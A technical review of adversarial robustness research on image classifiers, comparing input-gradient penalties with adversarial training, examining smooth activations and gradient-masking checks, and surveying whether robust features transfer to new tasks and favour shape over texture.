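In the one-weight example, h = 0.01 gives an estimate of 2.02 for the gradient and 4.08 for its square. Both estimates are too high because the loss curves upwards, so the finite difference also penalises some curvature. Finlay and Oberman count this as an advantage. But their h of 0.01 is a fiftieth of the standard L2 radius on CIFAR-10, so the penalty is affected by curvature only very close to the training image.

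### Why researchers judged it inferior

Ross and Doshi-Velez tested the penalty on small convolutional networks that classified handwritten digits, letters and house numbers. The penalised networks resisted adversarial examples made for other networks. At perturbations above 0.3, the radius used in adversarial training, they generally did better than the adversarially trained networks. However, the penalised networks seemed vulnerable to attacks aimed at them. The adversarial training used a weak, one-step attack, so the experiment gives little evidence of how the penalty would compare with PGD training.

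Simon-Gabriel and colleagues compared gradient penalties with adversarial training on CIFAR-10, using networks with six convolutional layers and ReLU activations. They trained with L1 and L2 penalties, one-step attacks and seven-step PGD, each at many strengths. All the methods gave about the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability. The L1 and L2 penalties were nearly interchangeable, because the two norms of the gradient rose and fell together. But the test attack changed pixels by at most 0.5% of their range, or about 1.3/255. The first-order formula should work best at such small radii, so the match may not hold at 8/255.

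Finlay and Oberman worked out what a small gradient can guarantee at larger radii. Let the gap be the probability of the correct class minus the highest probability of any other class. No attack of size ε can change a correct prediction if

(gap − ω(ε)) / ‖∇gap‖∗ ≥ ε

where ‖·‖∗ is the dual norm and ω(ε) is the most by which the linear approximation can underestimate the damage within ε of any image. A small gradient is therefore not enough. The gap must also be large and the network nearly linear around the image.

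In their measurements on CIFAR-10, an ordinary network's gradient had an average L2 norm of 3.05, and ω(0.5) was about 1.80. A gradient penalty reduced these to 0.35 and 0.02, and adversarial training reduced them to 0.40 and 0.02. For an image with a gap of 0.7 and a gradient of average norm, the left side of the condition is about 1.9 in the penalised network, above the required 0.5, but negative in the ordinary network.

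The condition is exact, but nobody can compute ω(ε) exactly for a large network. Finlay and Oberman estimated it by sampling, which can make the result too optimistic. For one penalised network at an L∞ radius of 8/255, the estimate implied errors on at most 55.3% of images, but real attacks caused errors on 58.7%.

Each network was attacked with four methods, including one that uses no gradients, and only the most successful attack on each image was counted. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under L∞ attack for networks with ReLU activations.

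| Training | Clean | 2/255 | 8/255 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6% | 29.2% | 1.1% | 2.1 |
| Squared L1 penalty, λ = 0.1 | 93.6% | 75.1% | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| Squared L1 penalty, λ = 1 | 91.0% | 81.5% | 41.3% | 5.2 |
| Adversarial, radius 2/255 | 93.8% | 83.2% | 46.1% | 10.8 |
| Adversarial, radius 8/255 | 83.7% | 77.1% | 54.0% | 12.1 |

The penalty provides real robustness in about half the training time of adversarial training, and Finlay and Oberman call it competitive. But at 8/255, the network trained with the stronger penalty is 13 points less accurate than the one adversarially trained at that radius. The network adversarially trained at 2/255 also beats it in all three accuracy columns.

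The ImageNet experiment measured how often a ResNet-50 trained with the penalty had the correct class among its top five guesses. The stronger penalty raised this from 9.8% to 47.2% at 2/255, half the standard radius, but at 8/255 it reached only 4.1%. The experiment included no adversarially trained network for comparison because training one would have taken too long. Researchers had good reason to prefer adversarial training, given results like these and the fact that gradient masking had undone several earlier defences that relied on small gradients.

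### A much smaller gap on ImageNet

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues returned to the penalty in 2024 with a Swin-B transformer, the base-sized version of a modern image classifier. They minimised

0.8 × loss(x) + 1.2 × ε‖∇x loss(x)‖₁

with ε = 4/255. The first-order formula would give both terms the same weight, so this penalty is 1.5 times as strong as the formula suggests. They used double backpropagation on unattacked images and compared the result with adversarial training that used three PGD steps. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack.

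| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% | 1.85 |
| Adversarial | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% | 2.94 |

At 4/255 the penalised network has 92% of the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy and slightly higher clean accuracy. Training it takes 63% of the compute per batch, because the penalty needs five passes through the network and three-step adversarial training needs eight.

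The gap grows from 0.4 points at 1/255 to 1.2 at 2/255 and 4.5 at 4/255, as one would expect if the penalty controls the slope at each image but not the network's behavior further away. However, the adversarially trained network was trained at 4/255, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues note that training it at a smaller radius might have widened the gap at that radius. They also ran 100-step PGD at radii up to 32/255, and the gap never reached 10 points.

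A stronger penalty narrows the gap further. Changing the weights to 0.6 and 1.4 and training for another 30 epochs (passes through the data) raised robust accuracy at 4/255 to 52.5%, but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points. The apparent size of the gap therefore depends partly on which quantity one holds equal.

The method also worked on CIFAR-10, where a small residual network trained with the penalty reached 77.7% clean accuracy and 39.6% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Adversarial training gave 69.8% clean accuracy and 42.1% under attack. The penalised network was 2.5 points less robust but about 8 points more accurate on clean images.

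### Smooth activations

The penalty was nearly the same as in earlier work, so Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues looked for another reason it now worked, and suspected the activation function. Swin transformers use GELU, which multiplies its input by the probability that a standard normal variable is smaller than that input. GELU behaves much like ReLU for large inputs, but it curves smoothly around zero, where ReLU has a corner. SiLU has a similar shape to GELU.

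To test this, they replaced the ReLU activations in a trained ResNet-50 with GELU or SiLU. This reduced clean accuracy to zero, so they retrained each version for three epochs, including the ReLU one for consistency. They then trained copies of each network for 50 epochs, either with the penalty or adversarially. The table gives ImageNet accuracy, with AutoAttack at 4/255.

| Activation | Penalty, clean | Penalty, robust | Adversarial, clean | Adversarial, robust |
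|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.9% | 6.8% | 59.5% | 31.6% |
| GELU | 60.3% | 30.0% | 59.3% | 32.6% |
| SiLU | 61.8% | 30.6% | 60.6% | 33.4% |

Changing the activation raised robust accuracy by about 23 points with the penalty, but by less than 2 points with adversarial training. With either smooth activation, the penalised network came within 3 points of the adversarially trained one in robust accuracy and had slightly higher clean accuracy.

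Their explanation is that the penalty requires the network's gradient to change smoothly as training adjusts the weights, and in a ReLU network it does not. For example, the slope of a single neuron, ReLU(wx + b), is w when the neuron is active and zero otherwise. A small change in b does not affect the slope unless it switches the neuron on or off, in which case the slope jumps. Double backpropagation therefore gives the penalty a gradient of zero with respect to b, and training can reduce the slope only by shrinking w. With a smooth activation σ, the slope is wσ′(wx + b), which changes with b at the rate wσ″(wx + b), so training can account for the effect of b on the penalty.

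The ReLU network's low clean accuracy supports this account. The network failed to fit the data, which suggests that gradient descent could not find a good solution under so strong a penalty. If its only problem had been sensitivity that the penalty did not measure, it should have classified clean images well and failed only under attack.

Input-gradient penalties can still improve the robustness of ReLU networks, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues and Finlay and Oberman both found. The corner in ReLU seems to limit how strong the penalty can be during training, at least with the training settings tried so far.

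Those settings matter even for smooth networks. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues needed an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight (a version of Adam) and a very low learning rate at the start. Without either, accuracy collapsed at the penalty strengths needed to compete with adversarial training. The average L1 norm of the input gradient is about 100 times larger in an ordinary Swin-B than in an adversarially trained one, so the penalty is very large at first and then falls quickly. They also increased the penalty's strength gradually over the first five epochs. Earlier groups may have missed the method's potential because of their training settings as well as their use of ReLU.

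More smoothness is not always better. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, used families of activations whose sharpest bend they could adjust. One family is

σ(x) = x / (1 + e^(−αx))

which has a maximum second derivative of α/2. SiLU is the case α = 1, and very large values of α give almost exactly ReLU. They trained networks adversarially on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 by three methods and tested them with AutoAttack. Robust accuracy peaked when the maximum second derivative was between 4 and 10, and it fell on both sides. Their explanation is that too little curvature limits what the network can compute, while too much makes the loss change too sharply with the weights.

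The maximum second derivative is 0.5 for SiLU and about 0.8 for GELU, both well below that range, so a sharper activation might improve the adversarially trained ResNet-50s. It is unclear whether it would also help the penalised ones, because all three methods that Yu and colleagues used train on attacked images, and the penalty depends much more directly on the second derivative than those methods do.

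### Checks for gradient masking

In addition to the standard AutoAttack test, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran several checks on the penalised Swin-B:

- Doubling the number of steps in AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks increased their success rate by only 0.02 points, and adding further attacks with other losses increased it by 0.08.
- Adversarial examples made for the adversarially trained network left the penalised network with 63.6% accuracy, compared with 54% under the same attack aimed directly at it. With masked gradients, one would expect the borrowed examples to work better.
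- Accuracy fell smoothly to zero as the radius grew.

Qin and colleagues had seen one-step adversarial training fail because the network learned a sharply curved loss. In this comparison, the one-step network was almost as robust as the penalised network for the first 43 epochs, but then its robustness collapsed. By epoch 57 it had 52% accuracy under a one-step attack but only 9.8% under 100 steps of PGD. The penalised network did not collapse in 100 epochs, perhaps because the penalty always discourages a steep slope at the training image.

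These checks make gradient masking unlikely. No independent group appears to have replicated the ImageNet result yet or designed an attack specifically for it. The released code and models should make both possible.

All the Swin transformers, including the adversarially trained one, started from the weights of an ordinary, accurate ImageNet network, which reduced training from 300 epochs to 100. The comparison is fair in that respect, but it shows only that a penalty can make an already accurate network robust. The result might be different starting from random weights, because the early stage of training is so unstable.

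### What the penalty misses

The two robust Swin transformers are nearly alike at the clean images but differ more around them. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested how close to linear the loss is around each image. They picked two random points within 4/255 of the image and compared the loss at a point between them with the value a straight line would give. The average squared error was more than twice as large in the penalised network as in the adversarially trained one, but far smaller in both than in the ordinary network.

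Also penalising the gradient at random nearby points helps little. Ten more epochs of training with random noise added to the images raised robust accuracy from 51.7% to 52.0%. The remaining weakness therefore seems to lie in particular directions that an attack finds but random noise rarely does. In the opposite experiment, penalising the adversarially trained network's gradients at attacked images for one epoch raised its robust accuracy from 56.1% to 56.5%.

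One suggested explanation for why adversarial training does better is that the penalised network may have overfitted to the clean images. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had seen something similar on CIFAR-10, where gradients shrank on the training images during training but grew on the test images. However, PGD training did not solve that problem either, so overfitting can't fully explain the difference.

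Some recent penalties are designed mainly to reduce computation. Tsyganov and colleagues penalised an operator norm of the Jacobian and found that applying the penalty only once every few updates still improved robustness and added almost no training time. They tested their networks with one-step attacks and PGD, both of which gradient masking can defeat. Johnson and Rim's single-cell penalty, which matched adversarial training only at a small radius, takes no derivative with respect to the input and needs about as much computation as 2.8 PGD steps.

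Lunk and colleagues analysed a variant of adversarial training that penalises how far an attack within ε can push the network's output towards the wrong class. On CIFAR-10, its results were very similar to those of adversarial training, with slightly higher robust accuracy, but it requires the same worst-case search, which the gradient penalty avoids.

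## Do robust features transfer better, and do penalised ones?

An input-gradient penalty can reproduce most of the robustness of adversarial training and, on ImageNet, its readable gradients. It is less clear whether the penalised features are as useful on new tasks, because nearly all the evidence on transfer comes from adversarially trained networks. Those networks often transfer better than ordinary ones, but the largest gains are on small images enlarged to ImageNet size, where a preference for coarse detail might be enough to explain them.

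### Twelve new tasks

Salman and colleagues trained ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and two wider versions of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, both ordinarily and adversarially, using L2 radii from 0.01 to 5 for the adversarial training. They then adapted the networks to 12 other image datasets, either by keeping the features frozen and training only a new final layer, or by full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights. The table shows half of the datasets, using the best architecture and radius for each, which somewhat favours adversarial training.

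| Dataset | Frozen, ordinary | Frozen, adversarial | Fine-tuned, ordinary | Fine-tuned, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.3% | 95.5% | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.1% | 81.2% | 86.2% | 89.2% |
| Cars | 44.5% | 51.4% | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| Aircraft | 38.5% | 44.2% | 86.2% | 86.3% |
| Food | 65.7% | 69.3% | 88.6% | 89.1% |
| Pets | 91.9% | 92.1% | 94.4% | 94.4% |

The adversarially trained networks did at least as well as standard ones on all 12 datasets when their features were frozen. With full fine-tuning, their advantage was under two points on every dataset except CIFAR-100. Most of the advantage therefore disappears once a network can learn new features from enough data.

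These gains are surprising because more accurate ImageNet networks usually transfer better, and adversarial training lowers ImageNet accuracy (from 75.8% to 62.8% for a ResNet-50 at radius 3). Salman and colleagues suggest that accuracy and robustness each help transfer, and that adversarial training increases robustness but reduces accuracy. To test this, they fixed the radius at 3 and varied the architecture. ImageNet accuracy then predicted fine-tuned CIFAR-10 accuracy better than it did for ordinary networks (R² of 0.97, against 0.79). They say it is still an open question why robustness helps, but point to Engstrom and colleagues' finding that one can roughly reconstruct an image from a robust representation.

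Part of the gain on full-sized photographs may not come from robustness. In the widest network, raising the radius from 0 to 0.01 increased frozen-feature accuracy from 65.0% to 69.3% on Food and from 79.8% to 89.9% on CIFAR-10. A change of that length, spread over a whole ImageNet image, alters each pixel value by less than 0.01/255. The other three architectures show no such jump, and on Food none of them gains more than half a percentage point at any radius. The ordinary version of the widest network may have transferred unusually badly. Salman and colleagues also report that extra width helps adversarially trained networks more than ordinary ones, but this comparison depends partly on the same network.

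### Better features or coarser ones?

The best radius varied greatly between datasets. For a ResNet-50 with frozen features, it was 3 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 1 on Aircraft, 0.1 on a dataset of bird species and 0.03 on Pets. This much variation suggests that adversarial training does not simply produce better features.

Salman and colleagues' explanation is that some tasks depend on finer detail than others. Suppose two classes differ only in the value of one pixel, by an amount d. An ordinary network can separate them however small d is, but a network trained to ignore changes up to a radius larger than d cannot. Image size also matters, because enlarging a 32×32 image to 224×224 turns each pixel into a block of about 49, which increases the L2 distance between two images about sevenfold. A network that ignores changes of length 3 in the enlarged image ignores changes of only about 0.4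 in the original, so it loses little of what distinguishes the classes.

To test the idea, they shrank the images in every dataset to 32×32, the size of CIFAR-10 images, and then enlarged them again. After this, the curves relating radius to accuracy looked much alike across datasets. For the ResNet-50, the best radius was now 3 on nine of the datasets and 1 or 5 on the others. The table compares the ordinary ResNet-50 with the one trained at radius 3, both with frozen features.

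| Dataset | Full size, ordinary | Full size, radius 3 | Shrunk, ordinary | Shrunk, radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 89.0% | 87.4% | 56.6% | 78.9% |
| Flowers | 91.3% | 86.5% | 66.7% | 78.3% |
| Pets | 90.9% | 82.5% | 54.0% | 69.4% |
| Food | 65.5% | 58.9% | 36.5% | 46.5% |
| Birdsnap (bird species) | 48.4% | 37.1% | 13.9% | 23.0% |

On every dataset here, the ordinary network does better on full-size images and the adversarially trained one does better once the images are shrunk. Removing the fine detail from Pets lowers the ordinary network's score by 37 points and the adversarially trained network's by 13. Much of the adversarially trained network's large gain on CIFAR-10 therefore seems to come from relying on coarse detail, which is all that an enlarged CIFAR-10 image contains. A penalty that made a network less sensitive to fine detail might have the same effect.

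Coarseness doesn't explain all of the gains, though. At radius 1, the ResNet-50 still gained 4.6 points on full-sized Aircraft images and 2.1 on Caltech-101. Salman and colleagues also tested networks trained on images with altered textures, another way to discourage reliance on texture, and these transferred worse than the adversarially trained networks on every dataset compared.

### Small target datasets

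The advantage of adversarially trained networks is larger when the new task has few training images. In *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned the last nine convolutional layers and the final layer of ImageNet-trained ResNet-50s on subsets of six datasets. Each cell of the table gives the ordinary network's accuracy, followed by the accuracy of the network adversarially trained at L2 radius 3.

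| Target dataset | 100 images | 1,600 images | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 23.5% / 37.9% | 62.1% / 77.8% | 95.3% / 96.0% |
| Japanese characters (KMNIST) | 34.3% / 51.8% | 74.1% / 85.0% | 98.1% / 98.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 48.5% / 51.9% | 79.7% / 83.8% | 95.4% / 95.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8.0% / 8.5% | 37.9% / 45.6% | 78.5% / 79.2% |

With 100 images, adversarial training adds 14 points on house numbers and 17 on Japanese characters, but with all the images it adds less than a point on any of these datasets. The features seem to give the network a better starting point, which matters less as it learns from more data.

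All six target datasets consist of small images that Utrera and colleagues enlarged, so a preference for coarse detail could again contribute to the gains. It can't be the only factor, because the house-number and CIFAR-10 images are the same size but the gains on them differ greatly. Utrera and colleagues note that the gains are largest on the datasets least like ImageNet.

On CIFAR-10, the training image estimated to have most influenced a prediction had the same label as the test image 78.6% of the time for the adversarially trained network and 55.1% for the ordinary one. This gap is much larger than the difference in their accuracy, which was about four points, so the adversarially trained network seems to group images by class more consistently. This is some evidence that its features are better, at least on images of this size.

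### Noise, blur and explicit penalties

If reduced sensitivity improves transfer, methods that reduce it with less computation should help too. Utrera and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet images with added random noise, limited to an L2 length of 3, the same limit they used for adversarial attacks. This network transferred better than the ordinary network on all six datasets, but less well than the adversarially trained ones. Adversarial training with one-step attacks improved transfer almost as much as training with 20-step attacks.

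Noise of that length is faint, at about 2/255 per pixel value, while an attack of the same length can change a prediction. The noise-trained network kept 74.0% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 57.9% for the one trained with 20-step attacks. The comparison therefore matches the size of the perturbations but not the robustness they produce. A network trained with stronger noise might have closed the gap.

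Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argue in *Adversarially Robust Models may not Transfer Better* that regularisation, meaning anything that restricts the functions a network can learn, explains transfer better than robustness does. They trained ResNet-18 networks with two explicit penalties on the layers before the last: weight decay, and a penalty on the squared size of the Jacobian, which is close to an input-gradient penalty. They then froze the features and transferred the networks from ImageNet to CIFAR-10 and from CIFAR-10 to house numbers. Increasing the penalties raised the transfer score, but strong penalties lowered robust accuracy.

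The score makes this result hard to interpret. It is

(target accuracy − source accuracy) − (the same difference for an ordinary network)

Suppose an ordinary network scores 95% on the source task and 40% on the target, while a heavily penalised one scores 85% and 35%. The penalised network is worse at both, yet its relative transfer score is (35 − 85) − (40 − 95) = +5. In Xu and colleagues' simplest theoretical model, tightening the restriction never reduces relative transfer, so a network that outputs zero for every image does at least as well on this measure as any other. They also report that simple regularisation gave better absolute accuracy than both ordinary and adversarial training in some cases, which is more relevant evidence for penalties.

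They tested coarse detail more directly by blurring the ImageNet training images, or shrinking and re-enlarging them, which raised the transfer score on CIFAR-10 and lowered robustness. Some of the apparent benefit of adversarial training for transfer to CIFAR-10 may therefore not require robustness, although the same problem with the score applies.

Older results on penalties are mixed. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018) found that removing weight decay substantially lowered accuracy on ImageNet and on every transfer dataset except Aircraft, but removing other kinds of regularisation improved transfer with frozen features. In *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (2019), a Jacobian penalty improved accuracy when a network was trained on one set of handwritten digits and tested on another, but so did the other regularisers tried.

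No published study appears to compare how well penalised and adversarially trained networks transfer at equal robust accuracy. The recent work on Lipschitz-constrained networks did not measure transfer either. The two Swin transformers that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained would suit such a test because they have similar clean and robust accuracy. If accuracy and robustness determine transfer, as Salman and colleagues suggest, the two should transfer about equally well. Fitting linear classifiers to their frozen features on the same 12 datasets would need little computation.

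### Does the robustness itself carry over?

Better accuracy on a new task doesn't guarantee robustness on that task. Utrera and colleagues cite earlier work by Shafahi and colleagues showing that networks lose robustness as fine-tuning changes more of their layers. The ordinary training used for fine-tuning doesn't optimise for robustness.

Yamada and Otani (2022), in *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, studied robustness to image corruptions such as blur, noise and snow, rather than to attacks. They fully fine-tuned four of Salman and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-50s to detect objects and to label every pixel in an image. The network trained at radius 0.1 performed best on corrupted ImageNet images, but on the new tasks it lost the largest share of its performance when images were corrupted. Networks trained at larger radii lost a smaller share but did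 worse on clean images. Yamada and Otani conclude that adversarial training doesn't help robustness transfer. The smaller losses at larger radii could also mean that some robustness transferred, but with lower accuracy.

Input gradients may transfer robustness between networks. The method in *What it Thinks is Important is Important* (2019) trains a student network until a second network can't distinguish its input gradients from those of a robust teacher. The student becomes robust without training on attacked images, and its architecture and task can differ from the teacher's. The paper reports that this works better than reusing the teacher's weights. A robust network's gradients on clean images therefore contain at least some of what makes it robust, and a penalty also acts on such gradients.

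*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) is a theoretical study of simplified transformers that learn a new classification task from examples in their input, without changing their weights. Adversarial pretraining makes them robust on tasks they have not seen, while ordinary pretraining can't achieve the best possible robustness even with unlimited tasks and examples. The paper compares adversarial pretraining only with ordinary pretraining, so it doesn't show whether a penalty would also work.

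### Modern pretrained models

Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) note in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* that nearly all widely used pretrained models are non-robust, partly because robust pretraining takes a lot of compute. They therefore tried to add robustness while fine-tuning six non-robust models, including vision transformers and CLIP models, which learn from images paired with text.

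Adversarial fine-tuning at a constant radius often failed. A Swin transformer fine-tuned on Aircraft at a radius of 4/255 reached only 7.7% clean accuracy and 4.8% under attack. When Ngnawé and colleagues started with ordinary fine-tuning and gradually raised the radius, the same model reached 73.8% and 32.0%. Large perturbations seem to prevent the network from adapting to the new task early in training. Ordinary features can thus be a useful starting point for a robust network, though earlier work had called robust pretraining necessary.

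Other training methods also improve transfer. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) compared ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet without labels with one trained with labels, none of them on attacked images. With frozen features, the best label-free network averaged 80.7% across the transfer datasets, compared with 74.6% for the labelled one. Most of the label-free networks also kept more accuracy under attack than the labelled one, but this advantage shrank with fine-tuning and largely disappeared in object detection and segmentation. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated Salman and colleagues' comparison with current pretrained models, so it is unclear whether adversarial training would still improve on them.

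### Perturbations that fool other networks

Attacks, like features, can transfer between networks. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) found across 36 models that perturbations made on adversarially trained networks fool other networks more often than those made on ordinary networks. This suggests that adversarially trained networks respond more to patterns that many networks share and less to their own quirks.

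Another explanation is smoothness. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, found that the transfer advantage is greatest for networks trained at small radii and reverses at large ones. They attribute this to two opposing effects. Adversarial training makes the loss smoother, so an attack depends less on the exact network it was made on. But it also makes the network's gradients less like those of ordinary networks, possibly because it trains on images that lie off the natural-image manifold. Input-gradient penalties also increase smoothness, and combining one with a method that smooths the loss with respect to the weights produced especially transferable attacks. The transferability of attacks is therefore weak evidence that adversarial training selects special features.

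Attacks also transfer between the two robust Swin transformers. Perturbations made on the adversarially trained network do more than half as much damage to the penalised one as attacks made directly on it. The two networks evidently share many weaknesses, perhaps partly because they started from the same weights.

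## Does adversarial training make networks rely on shape?

On the most widely used test, adversarial training roughly triples the share of a network's decisions that follow shape, but a newer test shows no such change. Adversarially trained networks also cope well with images that have lost their fine detail, which suggests that they may recognise objects more by outline than by surface. No published study appears to report results from either test for a network trained with an input-gradient penalty or a Lipschitz constraint.

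### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made images whose shape and texture belong to different classes. They used style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface patterns of another, to give a cat the skin of an elephant, for example. From 160 photographs of objects and 48 of textures they made 1,280 such images, covering 16 everyday classes. Four standard ImageNet networks had labelled all the source photographs correctly. The score, or shape preference, is

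shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Answers that name neither class are ignored. A network that gives 200 shape answers, 600 texture answers and 400 others therefore scores 25%.

When tested for shape preference on repainted photographs, people scored 95.9% and an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 22.1%. Geirhos and colleagues had also tried silhouettes and outline drawings, which networks recognised much less well than people did. Those pictures look very different from the photographs the networks had learned from, so the failure might have had little to do with shape. Repainted photographs reduce that problem. The preference also depended on the training images. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs repainted in the style of random paintings scored 81%.

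### Removing texture and breaking up shape

The first systematic study of adversarially trained networks, Zhang and Zhu's *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), used a different measure. They took the test images that each network labelled correctly, damaged either the texture or the shape, and counted how many the network still labelled correctly. Adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered images, which could itself affect the results, so they also tested an undertrained ordinary network. The table gives results for ResNet-18 networks on Caltech-256, a set of object photographs. "Near-binary" images have almost every pixel value pushed to its minimum or maximum, and shuffled images consist of square patches in random order.

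| Training | Clean | Repainted | Near-binary | Shuffled, 2×2 | Shuffled, 4×4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.3% | 16.8% | 20.0% | 84.8% | 51.5% |
| Ordinary, undertrained | 69.0% | 9.8% | 23.1% | 75.6% | 33.4% |
| Adversarial, L∞ 1/255 | 79.1% | 22.1% | 34.8% | 78.1% | 35.0% |
| Adversarial, L∞ 8/255 | 66.4% | 19.8% | 51.9% | 58.1% | 20.1% |

Shuffling also hurts the undertrained network, so part of that loss comes from generally lower accuracy. But the network trained at 8/255 loses much more, and it does far better on near-binary images. The gain on repainted images is small here, but it was larger on Tiny ImageNet, from 7.3% to 18.8%.

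Zhang and Zhu also filtered the Caltech images. When only coarse variation in brightness and colour remained, the adversarially trained network still recognised 71.1% of the images and the ordinary one 15.8%. When only fine variation remained, the adversarially trained network recognised 3.6% and the ordinary one 16.5%. They read this as support for the idea that adversarial training makes a network rely more on shape, since outlines are usually coarser than textures. The results are equally good evidence for the simpler explanation that it makes a network rely more on coarse variation, which would also explain much of the advantage in transfer to enlarged CIFAR-10 images.

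Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, applied the cue-conflict test to three architectures. For each, they compared a network trained ordinarily on ImageNet with one trained adversarially at an L2 radius of 3. They also tested each pair on altered versions of images that both networks had labelled correctly. The table's scrambled column averages over three patch sizes.

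| Network | Shape preference | Scrambled | Repainted | Black and white | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ordinary | 26.4% | 34.6% | 6.3% | 20.1% | 7.7% |
| AlexNet, adversarial | 65.3% | 16.9% | 9.1% | 35.3% | 9.3% |
| GoogLeNet, ordinary | 25.1% | 49.7% | 13.7% | 43.5% | 10.2% |
| GoogLeNet, adversarial | 65.6% | 31.2% | 12.5% | 44.6% | 24.1% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 22.2% | 58.0% | 10.7% | 17.0% | 4.0% |
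| ResNet-50, adversarial | 70.4% | 34.5% | 15.6% | 53.9% | 22.3% |

On average, shape preference rose from 25% to 67%. Scrambling the images hurt every adversarially trained network more than its ordinary counterpart, and all three adversarially trained networks recognised more silhouettes, though AlexNet gained less than two points. Chen and colleagues write that the adversarially trained networks did better on every kind of textureless image, but GoogLeNet did slightly worse on repainted ones. Accuracy changed less uniformly than the shape-preference score. The ResNet-50 that scored 70% still fails on more than three-quarters of silhouettes, so a high score does not mean that a network recognises shapes well.

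### Problems with the ratio

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, argue that the cue-conflict score can mislead. A network that follows shape on 8% of images and texture on 2% scores 80%, the same as one that follows shape on 80% and texture on 20%, although the second recognises one of the two cues ten times as often. The score can also rise when a network gets no better at recognising shape. If shape answers stay at 20% of images while texture answers fall from 60% to 20%, the score doubles from 25% to 50%.

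Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) found something similar in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*. They trained a classifier on the features of a ResNet-50 that had learned to tell how far an image had been rotated. The resulting network's shape preference was 32.3%, compared with 21.9% for a network trained on labels throughout, mainly because it followed texture less often (on 29.8% of images instead of 48.2%). It followed shape on 14.2% of images, hardly more than the other network's 13.5%.

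Kim and colleagues found a similar effect with quantisation, which stores a network's numbers in fewer bits. As they reduced ResNets from 32 bits to 2, the cue-conflict score rose but ImageNet accuracy fell. On the researchers' own measures, the networks became worse at recognising both shape and texture.

The images have faults too. When Kim and colleagues asked people to name both cues, they got the shape right 78% of the time and the texture only 42%. The test also restricts networks to the 16 classes. Ordinary convolutional networks name the correct shape on 20% of the images under that restriction, but on only 4% when they can choose from everything they have learned. (For texture the figures are 30% and 21%.)

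### A test with separate cues

Kim and colleagues instead made images that contain only one cue. Shape images show an object's contours as white lines on black, and texture images consist of rearranged patches from inside an object. Each kind covers ten classes chosen because that cue identifies them especially well, such as hourglasses for shape and strawberries for texture. People recognised 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures.

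For each image, Kim and colleagues rank all the classes by the network's scores and take 1 divided by the rank of the correct class, so second place counts as 0.5. The average over the shape images is the network's shape sensitivity, and the average over the texture images is its texture sensitivity. Dividing shape sensitivity by the sum of the two gives a new preference score.

Compared with an ordinary ResNet-50, 12 adversarially trained ones from Salman and colleagues shifted strongly towards shape on the cue-conflict test (p = 5 × 10⁻⁵) but showed no significant shift on the new preference score (p = 0.49). The table gives some of the individual results.

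| Training | Cue-conflict score | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Adversarial, L2 0.05 | 27% | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Adversarial, L2 1 | 53% | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Adversarial, L2 3 | 69% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Adversarial, L2 5 | 74% | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Adversarial, L∞ 8/255 | 74% | 0.53 | 0.50 |

The cue-conflict score rises steadily with the radius, while shape sensitivity mostly falls. At radius 3, both sensitivities are about 12% lower than in the ordinary network. ImageNet accuracy falls by a similar proportion, so the network may just be a somewhat worse classifier. Kim and colleagues conclude that adversarial training doesn't increase the use of either cue. That holds for the networks as a group, but the one trained at the smallest radius is clearly better at shape.

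### Why the two tests disagree

The ratio's weakness explains at most part of the shift in the cue-conflict score. Chen and colleagues report that each of their networks, tested on 1,200 images, gave between 669 and 877 answers that matched either the shape or the texture. The ordinary ResNet-50 therefore gave at most about 195 shape answers, and the adversarially trained one gave at least about 470. Texture answers fell from at least 520 to at most 260. Both changes are large, so adversarial training does alter how a network responds to these images.

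Kim and colleagues' test instead measures how well a network recognises shape and texture separately. None of its images contains competing cues, and its shape and texture images come from different classes. The results therefore need not predict which cue decides the answer when both are present. An adversarially trained network could be no better than a standard one at recognising an hourglass from its contours, yet still classify a cat with elephant skin by its outline.

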